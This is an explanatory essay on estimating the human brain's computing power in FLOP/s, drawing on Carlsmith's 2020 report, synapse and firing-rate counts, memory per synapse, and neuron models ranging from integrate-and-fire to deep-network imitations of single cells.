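# Estimating the Brain's Computing Power, and Whether Intelligence Can Be Measured by One Number

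## What it means to match the brain with a computer

For more than sixty years, scientists and forecasters have tried to estimate the computing power of the human brain. The mathematician John von Neumann attempted this in 1958. Many later estimates come from people who want to know when machines will be able to do what people do. They use past prices to work out how quickly computing gets cheaper. If the brain's work amounts to a certain number of operations per second, they can then calculate when a given sum of money will buy that many. The roboticist Hans Moravec used this reasoning in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) to predict that the necessary hardware would be available in cheap machines in the 2020s.

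Such a forecast assumes that the brain's work can be measured in the units used for computers. It also tends to assume that intelligence is a quantity, and that a machine could have as much of it as a person. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, examines the first assumption at length. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than thirty experts and found that people often quote a figure for the brain without saying what it measures.

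### Neurons, synapses and spikes

The human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, which are cells specialised for sending and receiving signals, and roughly as many cells of other kinds. A typical neuron has a main body, branching dendrites that take in signals from other neurons, and an axon, a long fibre that carries signals away. The far end of the axon splits into many terminals. A synapse is the junction between a terminal and another cell, usually at one of that cell's dendrites.

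Pumps in a neuron's membrane keep the concentrations of charged particles different inside and outside the cell, which produces a voltage across the membrane. When the voltage reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charged particles rush in, and the voltage briefly jumps. This jump, called a spike, travels down the axon to the terminals, where it can release chemicals called neurotransmitters. These cross a narrow gap, bind to the receiving neuron and push its voltage up or down, which makes a spike there more or less likely.

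Modellers usually summarise the expected size of a spike's effect on the receiving neuron in a single number, the synaptic weight. Weights change with the history of activity on both sides of the synapse, and much of what neuroscientists know about learning concerns these changes. A neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it sends per second. The arrival of one spike at one synapse is a synaptic event, and most estimates that start from the brain's anatomy count these events. The brain has roughly 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses, or between one thousand and ten thousand for the average neuron, so a single spike causes many synaptic events.

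This textbook account leaves out several processes. Neurons also release slower chemical signals that diffuse to whole groups of cells, some neurons pass electrical current directly to each other, and some non-neuronal cells respond to synapses and influence them. These processes could matter to the brain whether or not they add much to the computing power needed to imitate it.

### Operations per second

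A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that the computer stores in a form like scientific notation. FLOP/s, the number of these operations per second, is the usual measure of computing speed in this literature. Moravec used an older unit, MIPS, or million instructions per second. An instruction may do arithmetic, but it may also move a number or compare two numbers, so MIPS does not convert exactly to FLOP/s. Carlsmith treats one of Moravec's calculations as roughly one FLOP. This approximation matters little when the estimates differ by factors of thousands.

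The numbers are so large and uncertain that writers on the subject give them as powers of ten. The figure 10^14 is a 1 followed by fourteen zeros, and each step up in the exponent, called an order of magnitude, multiplies the number by ten. Nvidia's V100, a graphics processor of the type that runs AI models, cost around $10,000 in 2020 and could perform up to about 10^14 FLOP/s, or 100 million MIPS if an instruction counts as an operation. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which had a budget of about $1 billion, performed about 4×10^17 FLOP/s, about as much as 4,000 V100s.

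If the computing power that a fixed sum buys keeps doubling at a steady pace, a tenfold error in the estimate for the brain shifts the predicted date of matching it by a little over three doubling periods, which a forecaster can tolerate. An error of six orders of magnitude shifts the date by about twenty.

### Four meanings of "the FLOP/s of the brain"

The question of how many FLOP/s are equivalent to the brain has no answer until we specify what the computer must do. Carlsmith compares it to asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge. Bricks can make a bridge, but the number depends on whether they must, for example, carry the same traffic or copy the shape of the girders. Carlsmith finds four groups of things that people might mean when they ask the question about the brain.

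In the broadest sense, matching the brain means having the computing speed needed to do its tasks by any method. A task is a relation between inputs and outputs under a time limit, such as reading a description of a hard software problem and producing working code within an hour, or reading a paper submitted to *Nature* and writing a competent review within a week. The machine does not have to be conscious. The standard is a generic human brain, not the combined best performance of every human in every field. Human brains differ in size by no more than about a factor of two, so the choice of brain hardly affects an estimate in powers of ten.

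Many people mean something narrower, the computing power needed to do the tasks the way the brain does them. But it is hard to say how close the imitation must be. Carlsmith cites Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), who estimated the computing power needed to emulate a brain at different levels of detail. Their estimates range from 10^15 FLOP/s, for a model of populations of neurons, to 10^43 FLOP/s, for one that follows the random behaviour of single molecules. At the other extreme, a program might divide its work between two "hemispheres" as the brain does, but use methods within them that no brain uses. The definition needs a rule that excludes this program without requiring a simulation of single molecules, and Carlsmith has not found one that isn't arbitrary.

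The same difficulty arises with the MOS 6502, an early microprocessor that engineers understand completely. To reproduce the way it runs the video game *Donkey Kong*, one could simulate each transistor, each logic gate, or only the results of the circuits that add numbers. All of these are faithful descriptions, but they require very different amounts of computation. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested checking any definition of the brain's FLOP/s by applying it to a V100 and seeing whether the result is 10^14. A definition that requires copying the lowest level of the mechanism fails this check, because simulating the V100's transistors would take far more operations than the V100 performs.

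A forecaster may care most about systems that engineers could actually find, and so might estimate, for instance, the FLOP/s of the first human-built system that does the tasks. This bears more directly on dates than the other meanings do, but it requires a prediction about research as well as about brains. The nematode worm *C. elegans* shows that engineers can have enough computing power without knowing how to build the system. It has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), emulating its nervous system is within reach of a modern graphics processor. Yet when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations, for reasons other than a lack of computing speed.

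The remaining meanings liken the brain to a built computer and depend on how many operations the brain performs. But an operation is whatever the analyst chooses to treat as basic. Ion channels open and close far more often than spikes arrive at synapses, and counting either requires a reason for choosing it over something else. Carlsmith thinks a different analogy is more promising. It measures a machine by the fewest FLOP/s needed for the hardest computation that an arbitrarily skilled programmer could make it perform. For a V100, this correctly gives 10^14 FLOP/s. For a brain, someone must first decide what counts as programming. Teaching a person through talk and books surely does, but rewiring the cells at will would amount to building a new device.

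These distinctions matter even where the numbers agree. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to do the brain's tasks, given the right software. He also gives a median estimate of about 10^15 FLOP/s for running one type of brain model, which has a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, each playing roughly its biological role. If someone discovered that a simple program could replace thousands of neurons, doing the tasks would take less computing power, but running the neuron-by-neuron model would not.

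### Why enough is not the least

The bridge example also shows what a study of the brain can establish. If a builder calculates that 100,000 bricks could do the job of all that steel, the minimum needed is at most 100,000. The builder cannot tell how much smaller it might be, having studied one bridge and not the limits of bridge-building.

Estimates from the brain work the same way. If a model of a certain size reproduces what the brain does, that size is enough, but a more efficient design might need much less. Some tasks plainly can be done with less, such as multiplying two long numbers, which takes a person a vast number of spikes and a computer a single operation. Recognising a predator is a fairer test, because evolution did not shape the brain for long multiplication. Christiano expects that on at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use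 most of its resources. If he is right, we could also learn something from the brain about the minimum computing power needed. Carlsmith did not investigate the claim, and it is hard to see how anyone could confirm it without knowing the best possible method for the task.

A forecast based on the brain's estimated speed could be too late or too early. If designers find better methods than evolution did, a machine might do everything a person can before it reaches that speed. A machine might also far exceed that speed and do very little, because nobody has written or trained the software. A learning system has to run a great many times before it performs well, so training it takes far more computation than using it briefly afterwards.

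### Memory and bandwidth

A computer needs speed, but it must also hold the information it works on and move it to the circuits that do the arithmetic. Moravec estimated the brain's memory as well as its processing power. In a reply to critics published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), he wrote that most of our intuitive intelligence needs "Teraops as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge", meaning trillions of operations per second and trillions of bytes.

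The V100 processor holds about 3×10^10 bytes, by Carlsmith's figures. If the brain stores its memories in its synaptic weights, and each weight takes one byte, the brain holds 10^14 to 10^15 bytes. Storing that much would take roughly 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, even if one were fast enough to do all the arithmetic.

Bandwidth, the rate at which data can move, is just as limiting. Each second, a V100 can fetch about 10^12 bytes from its memory and perform up to 10^14 operations, so it must do about a hundred operations on each byte to run at full capacity. A simulation that fetched a one-byte weight for every synaptic event and did only one operation with it would leave about 99 per cent of the processor's capacity unused.

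Computation and memory can partly substitute for each other. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store all the synaptic weights, so his program regenerated the simulated anatomy at every time step, which used more operations but less memory. At the opposite extreme, a table with an answer to every possible input would need almost no arithmetic but an absurd amount of storage. Carlsmith sets both problems aside by assuming adequate but not fantastic amounts of memory and bandwidth, so his figures do not identify a particular machine that would be sufficient. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, however, estimates that a moderately detailed model of the human brain would need the memory of a cluster close in capability to Colossus, the data centre of the AI company xAI. It also warns that the links between chips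 can slow a simulation even when there is enough memory.

### An ordering, a unit and a zero

Saying that a machine has as much of something as a brain and saying that it has twice as much require different kinds of measurement scale. The usual classification of scales comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, who published it in 1946. *Measurement in Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that an ordinal scale gives only an order. The Mohs hardness scale, for example, ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by which ones scratch which, and the step from 3 to 4 need not equal the step from 8 to 9. An interval scale adds a unit, so differences are meaningful. Celsius is an interval scale, but its zero is arbitrary, so an object at 60 degrees is not twice as hot as one at 30. On the Kelvin scale, which starts from a true zero, the same objects are at about 333 and 303, so one is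 only about a tenth hotter than the other. Kelvin is a ratio scale, the type on which "twice as much" makes sense.

A unit of measurement needs a basis. People can lay rods side by side to see which is longer, and end to end to add their lengths. Early theorists of measurement proved that these two procedures together are enough to justify adding the numbers. Objects don't have to be joined in space, since electrical resistances can be added by connecting resistors in series. A property that can only be ranked today may acquire a unit later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* point out that methods other than the scratch test put hardness on a ratio scale.

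Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using Stevens's classification to guide the design of statistical software. They argue that this use ignores both old criticisms and newer developments in data analysis. Their objection concerns how to analyse data, and a claim that one thing has twice as much of a property as another still requires a zero to count from.

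Computing speed meets all of these conditions. One machine can perform more operations per second than another, two identical machines side by side perform twice as many as one, and a machine that is switched off performs none. Computing power in the wider sense includes memory as well as speed. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998) has a chart that rates animals and machines separately for speed and memory. If one machine is faster and another has more memory, neither ranks above the other until someone decides how much speed a given amount of memory is worth.

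Even ranking intelligence is difficult. Stevens's 1959 table, which *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces, lists raw scores as ordinal. It lists standard scores, which include IQ, as interval, but with a question mark. A test ranks people by their results on that test, but it is much less clear that this ranks them by intelligence, or that a single ranking could include people, animals and machines. A count of operations per second cannot settle either question.

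## Counting synapses and spikes

The most common way to estimate the brain's computing speed is to count synaptic events and allow a fixed number of operations for each:

operations per second = number of synapses × average firing rate × operations per synaptic event

Carlsmith uses 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, and 1 to 100 FLOPs per synaptic event. Multiplying synapses by firing rate gives 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events per second, so the total is between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s, a 10,000-fold range. A factor of 100 in that range comes from uncertainty about the biology, which better counts could narrow. The other factor of 100 comes from a judgement about how much of a synapse's behaviour a program has to copy. The formula covers only what happens at synapses and leaves out the computation needed to determine when each neuron fires.

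### Neurons and synapses

The number of neurons is the most certain part of the calculation. The usual figure of 86 billion is the average that Azevedo and colleagues (2009) found in adult male brains, give or take 8.1 billion. Many writers round it up to 10^11.

Synapses are much harder to count. They are only 200 to 500 nanometres across, so anatomists need an electron microscope to see them, and they start to decay shortly after death. Carlsmith uses a range of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, or an average of 1,000 to 10,000 for each of 10^11 neurons, which matches a standard textbook by Kandel and colleagues. AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence on the future of AI, gives a narrower range of 1.8×10^14 to 3.2×10^14. The neuroscientist Henry Markram uses 10^15.

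Many neurons have far more or far fewer synapses than the average. About 69 billion of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, and most of these are small granule cells with comparatively few synapses. That leaves about 17 billion neurons elsewhere, most of them in the cortex. If each had 10,000 synapses, the total would be 1.7×10^14, close to the lower AI Impacts figure. If the cerebellum added little, they would need nearly 60,000 each to reach 10^15. This suggests that the lower half of the range is more likely.

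Electron microscopy offers a partial check. Anatomists cut tissue into very thin slices, photograph each one and trace the cells from slice to slice. They recognise a synapse by the packets of neurotransmitter on one side, the narrow gap, and the dark thickenings on the facing membranes, as *Three-dimensional distribution of cortical synapses* describes. Programs now do much of this work. For *Cell-type-specific inhibitory circuitry from a connectomic census of mouse visual cortex*, neural networks traced the cells and detected the synapses in tissue from a block measuring 870 by 1,300 by 820 micrometres, almost a cubic millimetre.

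A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains about a billion synapses, according to *SynEM, automated synapse detection for connectomics*. *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015) reports 449 synapses in 180 cubic micrometres of rat hippocampus, a region involved in forming memories, or 2.5 billion per cubic millimetre. At the mouse density, the human brain, with a volume of about 1.5 million cubic millimetres, would hold 1.5×10^15 synapses. This is too many, because a large part of the brain is white matter, which consists mostly of axons passing through. If a third of the volume had the mouse density, the total would be 5×10^14, in the middle of the usual range. If that third had only a tenth of the mouse density, the total would be 5×10^13, below the range. The check therefore depends on the assumption that mouse and human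 tissue are alike.

Nobody will soon have a complete count of the synapses in a human brain. According to *On human nanoscale synaptome*, imaging one cubic millimetre of mouse cortex took 26,500 slices, five microscopes and almost six months, and produced more than two petabytes (2,000 terabytes) of data. A whole human brain at the same resolution would need about three million petabytes.

### How often neurons fire

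Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but only in bursts. Recordings from living brains usually find average rates between 0.01 and 10 spikes per second. Even these may be too high, because an electrode detects a neuron only when it fires. Shoham and colleagues (2005) suggested that recordings miss many nearly silent cells, perhaps more than 90 per cent of the neurons in the cat's primary visual cortex. Collins and Jin, in *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, analysed recordings from human patients and cited estimates that the silent cells may outnumber the reported ones by 30 to 1. If the reported cells averaged five spikes per second and the silent ones contributed almost nothing, the overall average would be about 0.16 spikes per second.

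The neuroscientist Peter Lennie reached the same number in 2003 from the energy use of the cortex. He estimated that one spike uses 2.4 billion molecules of ATP, the chemical that supplies cells with energy, and that the whole cortex uses 3.4×10^21 molecules per minute. That is enough for about 24 billion spikes per second, or between one and two for each of some 17 billion neurons, if the cortex used energy for nothing else. But neurons also use energy to maintain their resting voltage and to keep themselves alive. After allowing for these uses, Lennie estimated an average of 0.16 spikes per second per neuron. When he chose assumptions that all tended to understate the energy needed for a spike, the average rose only to 0.94. He calculated that an average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 would take more than the whole body uses.

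Carlsmith gives this argument the most weight, so his range stops at one spike per second. AI Impacts combines several kinds of evidence and prefers 0.1 to 2. The experts Carlsmith interviewed tended to assume 1 to 10. If 10 were right, the top of his estimate would rise to 10^18 FLOP/s, but Lennie's figure would have to be wrong by a factor of 10 to 100.

The multiplication could be inaccurate for two reasons. The formula applies Lennie's figure, which describes the cortex, to every synapse in the brain. Multiplying the averages also gives the right number of events only if neurons with many outgoing synapses fire about as often as neurons with few. Energy limits may rule out some combinations of high values. A spike that reaches 10,000 synapses uses more energy than one that reaches 1,000, so a brain with the highest synapse count might not have enough energy to sustain the highest firing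 rate.

### The older estimates

Carlsmith collected more than a dozen earlier estimates. In 1958, John von Neumann multiplied the number of nerve cells by the rate at which each could receive signals. Most later writers counted synapses instead, including the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, the engineer Carver Mead, the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the physicist Max Tegmark.

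| Estimate | Synapses | Spikes per second | Allowance per event | Stated result, per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| von Neumann, 1958 | none (10^10 neurons) | 14 signals per neuron | 1 bit | 10^11 bits |
| Merkle, 1989 | 10^15 | 10 | 1 synapse operation | 10^16 operations |
| Mead, 1990 | 10^16 | 10 | 1 "complex operation" | 10^16 operations |
| Freitas, 1996 | 10^13 | 10 | 1 bit | 10^14 bits, or about 10^12 FLOPs |
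| Bostrom, 1998 | 5×10^14 | 100 | 5 bits | 10^17 operations |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10^14 | 200 | 1 calculation | 2×10^16 calculations |
| Tegmark, 2017 | 10^15 | 1 | 1 FLOP | 10^15 FLOPs |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 0.1 to 1 | 1 to 100 FLOPs | 10^13 to 10^17 FLOPs |

Mead gives 10^16 synapses, ten spikes per second, and a result of 10^16, but the product should be 10^17. The synapse count is probably the error, since 10^16 would mean more than 100,000 synapses per neuron, and 10^15 would give the result he stated. Freitas's figure in FLOPs is low because he finished by converting bits to operations, counting each 64-bit word, the size supercomputers used, as one operation.

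The estimates by Merkle, Mead and Kurzweil are within a factor of two of each other, but this agreement is weak confirmation. Kurzweil assumed a tenth as many synapses as Merkle and a firing rate twenty times as high, so their results are close only because these differences nearly cancel. Both rates are also far above Lennie's 0.16 spikes per second, which would lower Merkle's result to 1.6×10^14 and Kurzweil's to 1.6×10^13.

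If we give every writer who counted synapses the same 10^14 synapses and one spike per second, Merkle, Mead, Kurzweil and Tegmark all get exactly 10^14. Bostrom gets five times as much because he allowed five bits per event, and Freitas also gets 10^14 bits before his conversion. Their disagreements were almost entirely about anatomy and firing rates. None of them tested the idea that a synaptic event is worth about one operation, so if that idea is wrong, their estimates are all wrong together. (Merkle also made a separate estimate from the brain's energy use.)

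The choice of unit affects the answer far more. In 2002, the philosopher Paul Thagard based an estimate on interactions between proteins and got 10^21 calculations per second, ten orders of magnitude above von Neumann's figure for neurons.

### The cost of a synaptic event

The argument for allowing one operation per event is that a program can store the receiving neuron's voltage as a number and add the synaptic weight to it whenever a spike arrives, which takes one FLOP. The program doesn't have to multiply, because a spike either arrives or does not.

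In an artificial neural network, each connection multiplies an activity level by a weight and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two FLOPs. But researchers usually treat the activity level as corresponding to a firing rate, and a real neuron needs several spikes to convey a rate. The comparison therefore suggests fewer than two FLOPs per spike at each synapse.

The additions do not need to be very precise either. A standard FLOP works on 32-bit numbers, while the biophysicist Christof Koch estimated in 1999 that a neuron's voltage has an effective resolution of only six or seven bits. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit operations would be enough.

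Real synapses are more complicated than this, partly because they are unreliable. The probability that a spike releases neurotransmitter ranges from less than 0.1 at some terminals to more than 0.9 at others. A program could copy this by drawing a random number to decide whether each spike has an effect. Paul Christiano thought that drawing from a good enough approximation would take little computation, and many models of neural networks leave the randomness out altogether. The unreliability may also be largely a way of saving resources, since a more reliable synapse needs more release sites. But Erik De Schutter, a computational neuroscientist whom Carlsmith interviewed, considered it an open question whether the brain controls the randomness in some complicated way, in which case a simple draw would miss something.

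The effect of a spike also takes time. Neurotransmitter opens channels in the receiving cell, and their conductance, or how easily charged particles pass through them, rises and then fades. The simple model replaces this with an instantaneous jump in voltage, which could change when the neuron fires. Rahul Sarpeshkar, an engineer who designs circuits modelled on biology, allowed at least 40 FLOPs per event for a response lasting 20 milliseconds. Other operations, including some for learning, brought his total to about 50. He assumed 240 trillion synapses and five spikes per second, or 1.2×10^15 events per second, which gave a lower bound of 6×10^16 FLOP/s. Two of the experts Carlsmith consulted thought a model could summarise the changing conductances easily or ignore them.

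Carlsmith's upper allowance of 100 FLOPs covers Sarpeshkar's figure and leaves some room for unknown processes, since much of the molecular machinery at synapses is poorly understood. No measurement shows that this allowance is large enough. Kurzweil, for example, allowed 1,000 calculations per event in a 2005 estimate to cover interactions within dendrites, and reached a total of 10^19 calculations per second.

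Updating every synapse at regular intervals, whether or not a spike has arrived, raises the estimate much more. Many brain simulations advance in steps of a millisecond. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, that means 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, which is 1,000 to 10,000 times the number of spikes the same synapses would receive at 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. At one FLOP per update, the low end of this estimate equals the top of Carlsmith's range.

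van Son (2018), in *Quantifying Resource Use in Computations*, shows what frequent updating does to a total. He takes 10^15 synapses, six bytes to describe each one, and about 500 steps per second, because neurons can fire at up to roughly that rate. The product is 3×10^18 bytes per second. His step rate is about 3,000 times Lennie's average firing rate. The total is not comparable with a figure in FLOP/s, however, because it measures how much information a device holds multiplied by how many steps it takes. By the same method, an ordinary desktop computer from 2007 scores about 10^18.

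A simulation can skip most of these updates if nothing relevant happens at a synapse between spikes. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues (2009), who built a large simulation of the cortex, updated each neuron every millisecond but did work at a synapse only when a spike reached it. Existing chips often waste computation multiplying by zero when most of a network is inactive, though Carlsmith regards this as an engineering problem that new designs can reduce. The case for frequent updates would be much stronger if synapses changed between spikes in complicated ways that affected later behaviour, for instance during learning.

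### Bits per synapse

The synapse count also gives an estimate of the brain's memory. Collins and Jin distinguish the brain's activity state, the pattern of firing at a given moment, from its storage state, the pattern and strengths of its connections. Speed depends on how often synapses are active, while memory depends on how many states each synapse can keep. A synapse with n equally likely states can store log2(n) bits, so two strengths give one bit and 32 give five.

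Bartol and colleagues estimated n from anatomy. They looked for pairs of synapses made by one axon on the same dendrite. Both synapses in a pair have received the same spikes and belong to the same receiving neuron. If this shared history sets their strength, they should be equally strong, and any difference shows how imprecisely the brain adjusts them. They could not measure strength directly in preserved tissue, so they measured the volume of the spine head, the small knob on the dendrite where the synapse sits. This volume is closely related to the synapse's strength.

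In 17 such pairs from three rats, the two spine heads were nearly identical in volume, typically varying by 8.3 per cent of the mean, compared with 39 per cent when one axon contacted two different dendrites. Across all the synapses, spine heads varied in volume by a factor of 60. Bartol and colleagues calculated how many sizes an ideal observer could distinguish within that range if they had to judge correctly between neighbouring sizes 69 per cent of the time. They found 26 sizes, each roughly a sixth larger than the last, which gives log2(26), or 4.7 bits. A stricter standard of 76 per cent gave 23 sizes and 4.5 bits, so the result hardly depends on the threshold.

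The 4.7-bit estimate depends on a small sample from one region of the rat brain. The researchers also excluded an unusual case in which an axon made three synapses on one dendrite and the middle one was larger than its neighbours. They regard 4.7 bits as a minimum because their measurements put an upper limit on the imprecision in synapse size.

Such precision is surprising because individual synapses release neurotransmitter unreliably. Bartol and colleagues propose that synapses average over many spikes. If each spike causes a release with probability p, reducing the relative variation to v takes (1 − p) / (p × v²) spikes. For p = 0.1 and v = 0.083, that is 1,306 spikes, or about 22 minutes at one spike per second. At Lennie's average of 0.16 spikes per second, it would take more than two hours.

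At 4.7 bits each, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses could hold about 60 to 600 terabytes. Other estimates of storage per synapse vary widely. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) cite evidence for 0.25 bits, one bit, and three to five bits, and Lahiri and Ganguli (2013) report that some synapses may have as few as two distinguishable strengths. At 0.25 bits, the total would be about 3 to 30 terabytes.

These figures cover only the strengths of the synapses, but a computer simulating a brain must also store which neurons they connect. Van Son allows 20 bits to identify the sending neuron among a million nearby candidates, 10 to 13 for the synapse's position on the receiving neuron, 16 for the states of the synapse's two sides, and 4 for differences in timing. The total is about 50 bits per synapse, or about 6,000 terabytes for 10^15 synapses.

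Storage capacity is also different from the amount that a brain can recall. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* treats the logarithms of the number of possible weights and possible targets as upper bounds. Only an observer with direct access to the synapses could be sure of reaching them, whereas a brain has to retrieve its memories through the firing of neurons. In a model of two-state synapses from *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, the stored information grows only with the square root of the number of synapses when that number is large. A hundred times as many synapses would then store only ten times as much, so multiplying the bits per synapse by the number of synapses could greatly overstate what a brain remembers, even if it correctly gives the space a computer needs to copy the weights.

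## How much happens inside a single neuron

The synapse count leaves out the step in which a neuron combines its inputs and either fires or stays silent. The brain has at least a thousand times as many synapses as neurons, but most programs update neurons far more often. They recalculate every neuron's state each millisecond, while a synapse can be skipped until a spike arrives, perhaps once a second or less. The more frequent updates roughly make up for the smaller number of neurons, so the total depends heavily on how many operations each neuron update takes. Published neuron models range from a few operations per millisecond to billions, which is a far wider range than the uncertainty about synapses and firing rates.

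Carlsmith narrows the problem by considering only the signals that pass between cells. A process inside a cell can affect what the brain does only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells. A program that sends the right signals at the right times can therefore summarise or ignore the rest of the cell's chemistry. How much computation this takes depends on how complicated the relation is between a neuron's inputs and outputs.

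### From integrate-and-fire to Hodgkin-Huxley

An integrate-and-fire model represents the neuron's voltage by a single number. Incoming spikes push the number up or down, and between spikes it drifts back towards its resting value. When it crosses a threshold, the model records a spike and resets the number. Izhikevich estimated in 2004 that such models need about 5 to 13 FLOPs per millisecond of simulated time, or 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s per cell. For 10^11 neurons, that gives 5×10^14 to 1.3×10^15 FLOP/s.

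The Hodgkin-Huxley model, from the 1950s, also gives the whole cell one voltage, but it uses differential equations to track how different types of ion channel open and close. Izhikevich estimated that it takes 120 FLOPs to simulate each tenth of a millisecond. That is 1,200 per millisecond, or 1.2 million FLOP/s per cell and 1.2×10^17 FLOP/s for the brain. The choice between these two textbook models therefore changes the total by a factor of roughly 100 or 200.

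The extra detail may not be necessary. Izhikevich argued that a simple integrate-and-fire model fails to reproduce some basic behaviour of cortical neurons, such as a firing rate that starts high and falls under constant input. But his model, which has only two equations, reproduces this and many other firing patterns using 13 FLOPs per millisecond. He claimed that it differs from a class of Hodgkin-Huxley-type models only by a change of coordinates. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, takes this as a sign that a well-chosen abstraction might reduce the computation needed by two orders of magnitude.

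Experiments partly support the simpler models. Gerstner and Naud (2009) reported that an integrate-and-fire model with a moving threshold predicted 59.6 per cent of the spikes of a pyramidal cell, the main excitatory type of neuron in the cortex, and 81.6 per cent of the spikes of an interneuron. No model could predict every spike, because a real neuron does not respond to the same input in exactly the same way twice. However, the experimenters injected current into the cell body of a neuron in a dish, bypassing the dendrites, where most inputs arrive. Neuroscientists cannot yet measure the full pattern of inputs to one cell in a living animal.

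Researchers also disagree about how accurate a prediction has to be. Some think that a neuron's average firing rate carries most of the information, and others that the timing of single spikes matters. The best test would be whether a model neuron can perform the real neuron's function, but nobody knows what that function is for most neurons. Carlsmith compares a partly successful model to a program that predicts the volume and turn-taking of a conversation but cannot produce a meaningful sentence.

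One circuit with a fairly clear function is the group of about 30 neurons that drives rhythmic stomach movements in crabs and their relatives. Hodgkin-Huxley models with a single voltage per cell reproduce its rhythms well. Prinz and colleagues (2004) simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of part of this circuit and found that very different synapse strengths and cell properties could produce similar rhythms. This suggests that a copy need not match every biological value exactly. But Eve Marder, an expert on the circuit, told Carlsmith that its mechanisms also ensure smooth transitions between modes of operation, which most computational models cannot capture.

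### A seven-layer network for one cell

Dendrites are the main reason to suspect that these models are too simple. They have their own voltage-sensitive channels and can produce local spikes. Moore and colleagues (2017) recorded dendritic spikes in living animals at five to ten times the rate of spikes in the cell body. Detailed models therefore divide the dendrites into many compartments, each with its own voltage.

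In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), Beniaguev, Segev and London measured the complexity of such a model by finding how large an artificial neural network had to be to imitate it. They first tried the method on an integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses. They trained the network to predict, from the spikes that had arrived over the previous 80 milliseconds, whether the neuron would fire in the next millisecond. A network with a single hidden unit was enough.

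They then tried to imitate a detailed model of a layer 5 pyramidal cell from the rat cortex that Hay and colleagues published in 2011. The model has 12 types of ion channel and an elaborate dendritic tree, and the researchers stimulated it with random patterns of spikes. Networks in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer failed. A temporal convolutional network, which applies the same filters at each moment to a window of the recent past, succeeded with seven layers of 128 channels each. It accounted for 94.6 per cent of the variation in the voltage at the cell body.

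For spikes, the network scored 0.9911 on a measure where 1 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5. The score is the probability that the network gives a higher spike rating to a random millisecond with a spike than to a random one without. When spikes are rare, a network can score well on this measure and still predict many false spikes. In the integrate-and-fire test, the neuron fired 2.1 times a second, and the researchers set the network's threshold so that it falsely predicted a spike in 0.2 per cent of the silent milliseconds. That is about two false spikes a second, nearly as many as the real ones, although many were probably close in time to a real spike.

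Most of the complexity came from NMDA receptors, which are found at excitatory synapses. Their channels pass more current when the voltage around them is already raised, so the effect of one synapse depends on whether its neighbours have just been active. The current also lasts for tens of milliseconds. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA conductances and left only faster receptors that do not depend on voltage, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units did just as well. This was partly because synapses on the most distant dendrites, which had mattered before, now had almost no influence on the cell's output.

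A single dendritic branch with NMDA receptors and nine synapses was also easy to imitate. A network with four hidden units predicted the branch's peak voltage almost perfectly, even when the synapses fired in regular sequences unlike anything in its training data. Networks needed seven layers only to imitate many branches acting together.

### From one cell to 2×10^21 FLOP/s

Carlsmith worked out the cost of running the seven-layer network, and its lead author told him that the estimate looked about right. The first layer takes 1,278 synaptic inputs over a window of 35 milliseconds and feeds them to 128 channels:

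1,278 × 35 × 128 ≈ 5.7 million multiply-and-add steps

Each of the other six layers takes 128 channels over 35 milliseconds and feeds another 128:

6 × 128 × 35 × 128 ≈ 3.4 million multiply-and-add steps

Each run of the network takes about 9 million steps, which Carlsmith rounds to 10 million. Each step is two FLOPs, and the network runs once per millisecond, so one neuron requires about 2×10^10 FLOP/s. For 10^11 neurons, that comes to about 2×10^21 FLOP/s, or 20,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range for synapses.

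| Model of each neuron | FLOPs per cell per millisecond | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple cut-off, applied every 10 ms | 0.1 | 10^13 |
| Integrate-and-fire | 5 to 13 | 5×10^14 to 1.3×10^15 |
| Izhikevich's two equations | 13 | 1.3×10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, one compartment | 1,200 | 1.2×10^17 |
| Seven-layer network of Beniaguev and colleagues | 2×10^7 | 2×10^21 |
| Detailed cell model of Hay and colleagues | very roughly 10^10 | 10^24 |

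Multiplying by 10^11 treats every neuron as a large pyramidal cell. Most neurons in the cerebellum are much smaller, and counting the network's computation only for the 17 billion neurons outside the cerebellum gives an estimate of 3.4×10^20.

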